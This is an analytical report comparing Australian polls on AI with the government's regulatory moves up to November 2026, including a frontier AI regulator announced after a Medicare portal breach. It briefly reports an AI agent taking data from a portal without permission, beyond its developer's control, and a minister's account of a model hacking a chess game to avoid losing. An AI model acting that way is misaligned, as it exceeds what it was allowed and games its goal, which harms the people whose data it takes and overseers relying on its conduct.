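The KPMG and Minderoo surveys found nearly the same views on AI's risks and benefits. In the University of Melbourne and KPMG's *Trust, Attitudes and Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2025), 46% of Australians thought the risks outweighed the benefits, the same share as in both of Minderoo's surveys. The share who thought the benefits were greater was 30% in KPMG's survey and 33–35% in Minderoo's.

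Results on trust in technology companies vary much more:

| Sponsor or researchers | What respondents said | Share |
|---|---|---|
| ANU and Google | They trust tech companies at least somewhat to develop or manage generative AI responsibly | 43% |
| Minderoo | They trust technology companies to develop AI responsibly | 39% |
| University of Queensland | They trust technology companies to ensure that AI is safe | 23% |
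| Privacy regulator | They trust AI companies | 4% |

The survey with Google as a partner has the highest figure, but Minderoo's is only four points lower. Wording probably explains most of the range. In the ANU and Google survey, 40% trusted the companies "somewhat" and 3% "completely", so counting only complete trust would give a figure close to the regulator's. The regulator's survey was also about privacy, where people may be especially wary of AI companies. Cyber Daily reports that the regulator's survey had 1,511 respondents, and MLex's *Only 4% of Australians trust AI companies, privacy regulator finds* (2026) dates the results to May 2026.

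The most optimistic results come from a survey by the Tech Council of Australia, which represents technology companies. The council surveyed 2,552 workers in September and October 2024 through an online panel run by Qualtrics. It published the results in 2025, shortly before the government's Economic Reform Roundtable, where AI regulation was much discussed, according to iStart's *Workers optimistic about AI’s role in work*.

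The council reported that most workers (51%) believe the government understands technology well enough to regulate it. The margin of error was 1.9 points, so the true share could be slightly below half. The question was about officials' understanding of "new technologies" in general, so someone could agree and still think those officials have written too few rules for AI.

The sample also leaves out retired people, who tend to want stricter rules. In Minderoo's August survey, 79% of people aged 60 and over leaned towards strict rules, compared with 64% of all adults. Those older people make up about three in ten adults, so without them the result would have been:

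(64% − 30% × 79%) ÷ 70% = 58%

Some people over 60 still work, so interviewing only workers would probably lower support for strict rules by less than six points. That is too little to explain the difference in tone between the council's report and Minderoo's.

How the answers were grouped explains more of the difference. The council described 78% of workers as "advocates, excited or curious" about AI at work. The largest of these groups, at 47%, chose an answer that began "I am okay with it" and added that they weren't actively seeking out the technology. Of all workers, about 30% were enthusiastic and 21% were concerned or very worried. Minderoo reached its 69% in much the same way, by adding people who chose a middle option to those who chose a side.

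The council also asked workers to pick the three biggest priorities for the government, which few AI pollsters have done. "Managing emerging technologies" came last of the fourteen issues in the published chart, with 6.5%, while the cost of living led with 51.5%. The council read this as either a favourable view of technology or a lack of urgency, and saw an opportunity for "greater enabling regulation". The ranking suggests that in late 2024 few workers wanted AI near the top of the government's list, but it can't show whether they favour technology, since a worker who fears AI may still worry more about rent.

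### The harms people want rules for

The Safe AI Campaign names jobs, privacy and criminal misuse as the public's main concerns. Misinformation seems to belong on that list too, based on the campaign's own data. When respondents named AI's biggest risk in their own words in January 2026, 22% mentioned jobs, 15% misinformation, 15% privacy and 11% crime. When they rated a list of harms, misinformation and criminal misuse tied for first, with 84% concerned about each, and job losses came seventh, with 77%.

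The other surveys produced similar lists. Respondents to the Tech Policy Design Institute's survey wanted the government to deal first with privacy and control of personal data, then jobs and workers' rights, then misinformation. In the ANU and Google survey, 74% agreed that generative AI threatens democracy by spreading misinformation during election campaigns, and 61% would ban AI from campaigns altogether. Verian found that over a quarter of people who had used companion apps, which simulate a friend or partner, felt the app encouraged emotional dependence.

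In May 2026 Talbot Mills asked 34 focus-group participants to choose, from a list of eight, the three areas where safeguards would do most to increase their trust in AI. The list included scams, chatbots for children and workplace surveillance, but nothing about AI escaping human control. More participants chose privacy than any other area. Many also wanted to know when businesses or government agencies use AI to make decisions, and some brought up Robodebt, an unlawful government scheme that used automated calculations to demand money from welfare recipients.

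Listing a concern can also lead more people to choose it, as may have happened when the Queensland team included catastrophe in its 2024 list of priorities. Talbot Mills's question is therefore the fairest comparison, because it had no list. In January 2026, 10% of respondents named loss of control, fewer than named jobs, misinformation, privacy or crime.

Loss of control matters more to people who want strict rules. In August 2025 Talbot Mills asked those who had chosen strict rules for their main reason. The most common answer was public safety and preventing harm (31%), a category that included catastrophic errors, and the second was keeping AI under human control (18%). But only 28% of all respondents had chosen strict rules, so people who wanted them mainly to keep control of AI were about 5% of the sample:

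28% × 18% = 5%

More people agree that AI could be extremely dangerous when a pollster suggests it. In the same survey, 59% agreed that AI is "an existential threat to humankind", including 27% who strongly agreed. In January, 68% were concerned about AI "becoming conscious, and surpassing our ability to control it", though this ranked sixteenth of the seventeen harms. The January question combines two ideas, since an AI system could escape human control without being conscious.

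Most Australians support the kinds of rules that would apply to frontier AI, the most capable models. In August 2025, 87% wanted companies to test AI for safety before release, and 82% wanted limits on its development and use until safeguards are in place. The Queensland researchers specifically mentioned frontier systems in their 2025 question about trust, and about nine in ten respondents welcomed safeguards.

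But Australians also want the government to regulate much less powerful AI. Herrington and her colleagues asked respondents about a professional, such as a doctor or journalist, who had used AI to write part of a document. They varied the profession and the amount of AI text at random. Overall, 61% of respondents wanted the government to regulate this kind of use. So Australians' support for testing AI before release doesn't show that they have frontier models in mind, since they may be thinking of a chatbot that gives bad medical advice.

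A government that introduced safety tests for frontier models would probably face little public opposition at first. The tests wouldn't address most of the worries people named, such as employers monitoring staff or political parties publishing deepfakes. Public support would be less certain if a popular model failed, because people would have to choose between losing a tool they use every day and keeping one that the government considers unsafe. None of these surveys asked which they would prefer.

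## What the government has done, and what part public opinion played

In early 2024, 86% of SARA respondents supported a new government body to regulate AI. The government considered binding rules that year, dropped them in 2025, and was still arguing against an AI regulator in May 2026. On 10 November 2026, Prime Minister Anthony Albanese announced one. Support had been high for nearly three years by then, so public opinion alone can't explain why he acted when he did.

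### Guardrails proposed and dropped

According to the Australian Government's *Safe and Responsible AI in Australia Consultation, Interim Response*, officials consulted on AI rules from 1 June to 4 August 2023. They heard from members of the public, advocacy groups, universities, companies, law firms and health organisations, and received more than 500 submissions. In the response, published in January 2024, the government promised an expert body to advise on guardrails, its term for requirements that make AI safer. SARA's fieldwork began the same month, so the survey can't have influenced the response.

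In September 2024 the Australian Government moved towards binding rules. Its *Proposals paper for introducing mandatory guardrails for AI in high risk settings* suggested ten requirements, including testing, human oversight and a way for people to challenge decisions that affect them. The requirements would also have covered the most capable general-purpose models. One option was to put all the requirements in a single AI Act.

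The Productivity Commission argued against this approach in an interim report in August 2025. It advised the government to make AI-specific rules only as a last resort, for harms that changes to existing law could not cover. It also advised the government to pause work on the guardrails until regulators had looked for gaps in existing law. The Commission estimated that AI could add more than $116 billion to the economy over ten years, and warned that poorly designed rules could reduce the gain.

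The Commission's argument works well for familiar harms but less well for frontier AI. A doctor who misdiagnoses a patient with the help of AI already answers to medical regulators, and a shop that uses AI to mislead customers already breaks consumer law. But no existing Australian regulator is responsible for how a company in California trains or tests a model.

By the end of 2025 ministers had reached much the same position as the Commission. Information Age's *Govt to introduce AI data centre laws in policy pivot* reports that they dropped plans for an AI Act that year and relied on existing laws and voluntary standards instead. In November, industry minister Tim Ayres and his junior colleague Charlton promised a body that would evaluate AI capabilities and advise where laws might need updating (*Establishment of Australian AI Safety Institute*).

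The Australian Government released its *National AI Plan* on 2 December 2025. Ministers wrote in the plan that the measure of success would be how widely Australians share AI's benefits and how well the government supports workers and protects their rights. The safety chapter, *Keep Australians safe*, leaves AI harms to the regulators already responsible for each field. Australian Mining Review covered the plan under the headline *Federal Government’s AI plan ‘abandons’ safety guardrails*.

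The government promised it would "not hesitate to intervene" if Australia needed more regulation. But it didn't say what would count as needing it, so nobody could tell whether a particular incident or level of public concern would be enough.

The AI Safety Institute began work in mid-2026. In *AI Safety Forum*, a speech given around that time, Charlton said the institute was already testing frontier models with partners and had agreements with its counterparts in the United Kingdom and Canada. He took the risk of AI systems pursuing unintended goals seriously, and told the audience about a model that hacked a chess game to avoid losing. But he said the institute would work with regulators "without being a regulator itself", which meant it couldn't order a developer to fix a dangerous flaw it found in a model.

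### The July 2026 framework

In *AI in Australia's interests*, a speech at the University of Sydney on 15 July 2026, Albanese promised mandatory national standards for AI. He also set up an Office of AI in his department to coordinate their design. Most of the detail concerned data centres and copyright. Operators of large new data centres would have to put at least as much energy into the grid as they take out, and AI companies would need artists' agreement to train on their work.

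Albanese said Australia could miss out on investment altogether if it tried to legislate for every possible risk. He also said no government could "press pause" on AI, and that his didn't want to. *AI in Australia's interests*, a media release on the framework by Albanese, Ayres and Charlton, mentioned safety mainly as something the government would address in the following weeks.

In *AI Consumer safety priorities*, ministers Rowland, Wells and colleagues then promised a digital duty of care, which would make AI companies responsible for building in safety and dealing with potential harms before they happen. They also promised privacy reform, work on workplace safety and a framework for automated decisions by federal agencies. These measures are much closer than data centre rules to the worries people named in surveys.

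In September the Department of the Prime Minister and Cabinet (PM&C) consulted on the national standards. PM&C's *Getting it right* (2026) covers large data centres and the training of AI models in Australia. According to Neely's *Australia is getting AI obligations, not an AI law* (2026), the proposals applied to data centres of 30 megawatts or more and included safety conditions, such as incident reporting, for companies training frontier AI. A company that trained its models overseas and only sold access to Australians would apparently have avoided the training conditions.

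### The Medicare breach and the inquiry

On 18 June 2026 an AI agent, a system that carries out tasks with little supervision, entered the Medicare Statistics Reporting Service portal and took information without permission. OpenAI, which had developed the agent, didn't tell the government until September. *Federal government announces new AI safety regulator, new requirements* (So, 2026) reports that the company sent the news to a generic public inbox.

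The breach did little direct damage. ABC News' *Australia to launch AI safety regulator after OpenAI's breach* (2026) reports that the portal was open to the public and that the information taken is now public. OpenAI apologised for the breach and its slow response. Albanese called the direct implications minor but the incident "completely unacceptable", according to Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026).

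It is unclear whether the breach broke any Australian law. This is a problem for the policy of relying on existing regulators, which depends on current law covering most of what AI can do. The three-month delay is also a problem, because the government can't respond to an incident it doesn't know about.

Parliament set up a joint select committee on AI in August, before the government learned of the breach. In October the committee sent Albanese its early advice. Xinhua's *Australian inquiry calls for independent safety checks of AI companies* (2026) reports that the committee wanted independent experts placed inside leading AI companies to report safety findings and incidents. It also wanted companies to give security agencies early access to new models as a condition of training them in Australia. OpenAI's chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, told the inquiry that the company would support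 mandatory incident reporting.

The committee may not have been a fully independent source of pressure on the government. The Queenslander's *‘Political’ concerns after AI inquiry’s letter vetted* (2026) reports that an adviser in the prime minister's office suggested changes to a draft of the letter and wrote "fine" beside some of the content. David Pocock, an independent senator, objected that the government was using the committee for political purposes. The committee's Labor and Liberal co-chairs insisted that it was working independently.

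The inquiry drew 575 contributions, which are useful for learning about particular problems but can't represent public opinion, because the contributors chose to take part. If a campaign persuaded 200 supporters of a regulator to write in, their share of the contributions could rise sharply without any change in what the public thinks. The same applies to the 500 submissions in 2023.

### The planned regulator

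On 10 November Albanese announced mandatory standards for all frontier AI companies operating in Australia and a regulator to enforce them. So lists six duties for the companies:

- keep security controls in place at every stage of development and deployment
- identify and reduce serious risks from their models
- notify the government of incidents
- allow independent assessment of their models
- publish and maintain safety and security frameworks
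- adapt as the technology and the standards change

The AI Safety Institute would assess the models, and the regulator could impose what ministers called significant penalties, though the government hasn't announced their size. A fine based on worldwide revenue might hurt the largest AI companies, which could easily pay a $1 million fine.

The government had also commissioned a rapid review of the Medicare incident in September. Xinhua's *Australia to introduce mandatory safeguards for AI developers* (2026) reports that Albanese accepted all 18 of the review's recommendations. Some ask the government only to "consider" a change, such as a new offence for a company that fails to take reasonable steps to prevent harm caused by its model. The government can accept that recommendation and still decide against creating the offence. It has published the recommendations but not the full review,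 and Albanese suggested this was for national security reasons.

The regulator doesn't exist yet. In late November the government still planned to legislate the standards in early 2027. It had released draft bills on privacy and the digital duty of care, which are separate from the frontier standards. None of the committee's recommendations is law. Dynamic Business' *Parliament wants Australia to go its own way on AI* (2026) reports that the committee's final report, out by 24 November, contains more than 40 recommendations, including a safety regulator and a permanent parliamentary committee on AI.

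A narrower rule starts sooner. Neely explains that from 10 December 2026, organisations covered by the Privacy Act must say in their privacy policies if they use computer programs to make, or substantially help make, decisions that could significantly affect people.

### Where policy meets opinion

The table compares government policy in late November 2026 with what people supported in surveys.

| What people supported | Result | Government policy | Match |
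|---|---|---|---|
| A new AI regulator | 86% (SARA 2024) | Planned, for frontier AI | Behind until November 2026, now partly met |
| Safety tests before release | 87% (Minderoo, 2025) | Independent assessment planned, timing unannounced | Partly met |
| Safeguards such as audits, incident reports and whistleblower protection | About nine in ten would trust AI more (SARA 2025) | Independent assessment and incident reports planned | Partly met |
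| Consent before companies use personal information | 89% (Minderoo, 2025) | Draft privacy bill | Under way |
| Employers consulting and retraining staff who lose work to AI | 85% (Minderoo, 2025) | Talks with employers and unions | Behind |
| No AI in election campaigns | 61% (ANU and Google) | Not among the July priorities or November duties | Behind |
| A six-month pause in AI development | About two-thirds (SARA 2024) | Albanese rejects a pause | Opposed |

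The planned regulator only partly matches the one in SARA's question, which was about a body to regulate AI. The planned one would oversee frontier companies, so it might do nothing about an employer who uses a simple program to monitor staff. Existing regulators would still handle most of the harms people named when Talbot Mills asked about AI's biggest risk.

The July framework also addressed AI's use of energy and water, the only harm about which concern had grown between the two Talbot Mills surveys.

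The government also has aims that the main surveys didn't ask about. It wants companies to train frontier models in Australia, and Telecompaper's *Australian AI committee backs data centre investment and local compute* reports that the parliamentary committee supports this too, with conditions. Australians might welcome the investment or object to hosting a technology many of them distrust, and their support for safety tests and concern about water don't show which. Pollsters asked about making companies liable for harm, but not about making it a crime to fail to prevent harm.

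### Who used the polls

Researchers and campaigners brought the polls into the debate to argue for policies they wanted. The SARA researchers used their results to call for stronger rules, and Australians for AI Safety used the 2024 survey to campaign for an AI Safety Institute. Kate Chaney, an independent member of parliament, used survey results in a white paper on AI policy.

The government created an institute about a year and a half after that campaign, but this isn't good evidence that the polls persuaded it. Other countries already had such institutes, and Australia belonged to their international network. An institute without regulatory powers was also the easiest of the campaigners' requests to meet.

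Ministers also cited polls, but to support a different policy. In *Speech to AFR AI Summit*, Charlton quoted the University of Melbourne and KPMG survey at length. Besides its finding on AI's benefits and risks, he cited its findings that 24% of Australians had any AI training, compared with 39% of people worldwide, and that Australians were less interested in learning more about AI than people in any other country surveyed. He concluded that a lack of trust was the greatest threat to an Australian AI industry.

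Charlton left out the same survey's finding that 77% of Australians think regulation is necessary. He attributed the distrust to people seeing the profits go offshore while the harm to their jobs, privacy and power bills stays in Australia. This is plausible, but the figures he quoted don't show whether it is right. He used the figures to defend the government's expectations of data centre developers and to announce that the AI Safety Institute was operational, not to propose a regulator.

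At the launch of the Tech Policy Design Institute's survey in May, Charlton said the way to earn trust was to make every regulator treat AI as part of its job. Both he and the campaigners could use polls to back their positions, because support for "regulation" leaves open who should regulate.

Albanese mainly referred to public opinion as "social licence", meaning broad public acceptance of an industry. Inside Story noted that his July speech went further than before in treating the AI industry's social licence as a critical issue. He quoted no survey figures in the speech. Union leaders also appealed to public distrust. According to interest.co.nz, Sally McManus of the Australian Council of Trade Unions said Australians don't trust AI because it offers working people no clear benefit.

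### The breach or public opinion

The Medicare breach explains the timing of the November announcement better than public worry about AI does. The Lowy Institute found almost no change in worry between March and November 2026, while the government went from arguing against an AI regulator to promising one, so worry alone can't explain the change.

The duties also closely match the breach. OpenAI took three months to report it, and companies will have to report incidents rapidly. An agent got out of its developer's control, and companies will have to maintain security controls during development. If ministers had mainly been responding to the public's biggest worries, they would probably have started with jobs, privacy and misinformation.

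But ministers were moving towards binding rules before they knew about the breach. Albanese promised mandatory standards in July, and parliament set up its inquiry in August. The September consultation paper also proposed incident reporting for companies training frontier AI. The breach had more influence if officials added that proposal after hearing from OpenAI than if they had already drafted it and the breach only led them to extend an existing plan.

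Even if public opinion did not change, it could have influenced the government's response. The breach put the subject on the agenda, which would explain why the government acted in November, and public opinion probably made a regulator a safe choice. A prime minister who expected voters to resent new AI rules might have settled for something milder, such as an apology and a promise from OpenAI.

Any of three other factors could have strengthened the case for a regulator, even without the Medicare breach. Capital Brief's *Bargaining chips* argues that the July speech headed off a fight with unions before the Labor Party's national conference the following week. The Straits Times' *Australia to adopt ‘mandatory’ AI safeguards* (2026) describes global unease after a series of hacking incidents involving companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic. In October, Australian agencies took several government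 websites offline after researchers used AI to find serious flaws in a common programming language.

The advice that cabinet received would be the most useful evidence, but cabinet papers normally stay closed for 20 years. Dated drafts of the September paper would be the next best, because they would show what the government planned before it heard from OpenAI. Polling that Labor commissioned in September and October could show whether ministers thought the breach had made AI an election issue.

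Comparing Australia with other countries could provide a rough test sooner. Americans, for example, are about as concerned about AI as Australians. If governments in equally worried countries without a similar breach also created frontier regulators in late 2026 or 2027, that would suggest global events or public concern mattered more than the Medicare breach. If they didn't, the breach would look more important. The comparison would be imperfect because governments also differ in how much they depend on the AI industry.

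### Whether policy should follow the majorities

The best argument for following these majorities is that deciding how much risk to accept is only partly a technical question. An engineer may be able to estimate the chance that a model causes a disaster, but has no special authority to decide whether a 1% chance of disaster is worth accepting for 20 extra years of life. Half of SARA's 2025 respondents rejected that trade. Everyone would share the danger, so there is a good case for giving the public a say in whether to accept it.

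Support for stronger rules also persists when people have to choose between alternatives. In the 2025 survey, for example, 74% were more worried about too little regulation than too much.

Opponents can point out that few Australians know of any AI law or of the government's plans, so most cannot judge whether the law has gaps.

People can want safe aircraft without understanding aviation law, and they can likewise set the aim of AI policy and leave the details to specialists. But polls about that aim can't settle whether the government should create a new body or, as Charlton preferred, strengthen the existing regulators, since the public could have the same aim either way. The Medicare breach is more relevant to that choice than any survey, because it showed that an AI company could go three months without telling the government about an incident.

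Another objection is that most of the surveys hid the cost of regulation. Suppose the Productivity Commission's estimate is right, and strict rules would cost Australia a tenth of the expected gain. Among 28 million people, that comes to:

$116 billion × 10% ÷ 10 years ÷ 28 million = about $41 per person per year

Many people might pay $41 a year for safer AI. A pollster could test this by varying the price at random to see when support drops. The 2025 SARA survey did include a trade-off, and 80% still accepted a ten-year delay for a lower risk of catastrophe. But people may find it easier to wait for inventions that don't exist yet than to pay a bill.

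The one-tenth loss is an assumption, and it could easily be too high for the rules announced in November. Those rules apply to companies that develop frontier models, so a café owner who uses a chatbot to write menus would have no new paperwork. The Commission's warning about costs applies more strongly to the 2024 guardrails, which would have covered many more organisations.

A new regulator also needs staff who can test models and investigate incidents, and Prins Ralston, who heads the Australian Computer Society, asked where they would come from. If the regulator can't hire them, Australians will pay for a regulator that does little to make them safer.

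Some opponents also fear that regulation would slow the use of AI. Charlton answers that safety rules build trust and trust increases use. But the University of Melbourne study showed that use at work can grow while trust falls, so preventing harm is a stronger argument for safety rules than increasing use.

A more serious danger for adoption is that a company might release its best models late in Australia, or not at all, because the market is too small to justify complying with the local rules. Australian businesses would then have to use weaker models than their overseas competitors. Anna-Maria Arabia, chief executive of the new Australian Council on AI Strategy, argues that the regulator will be effective only if Australia joins the frontier AI supply chain, for example by hosting the computers that train models. Companies with billions of dollars invested in Australia would find it harder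 to leave, but the government might also find it harder to penalise them.

OpenAI's support for mandatory reporting suggests this duty alone wouldn't make the company leave Australia. Independent assessment could be harder to accept if it delayed a release by weeks or months. The government hasn't said whether companies will have to wait for the assessment results before releasing a model in Australia.
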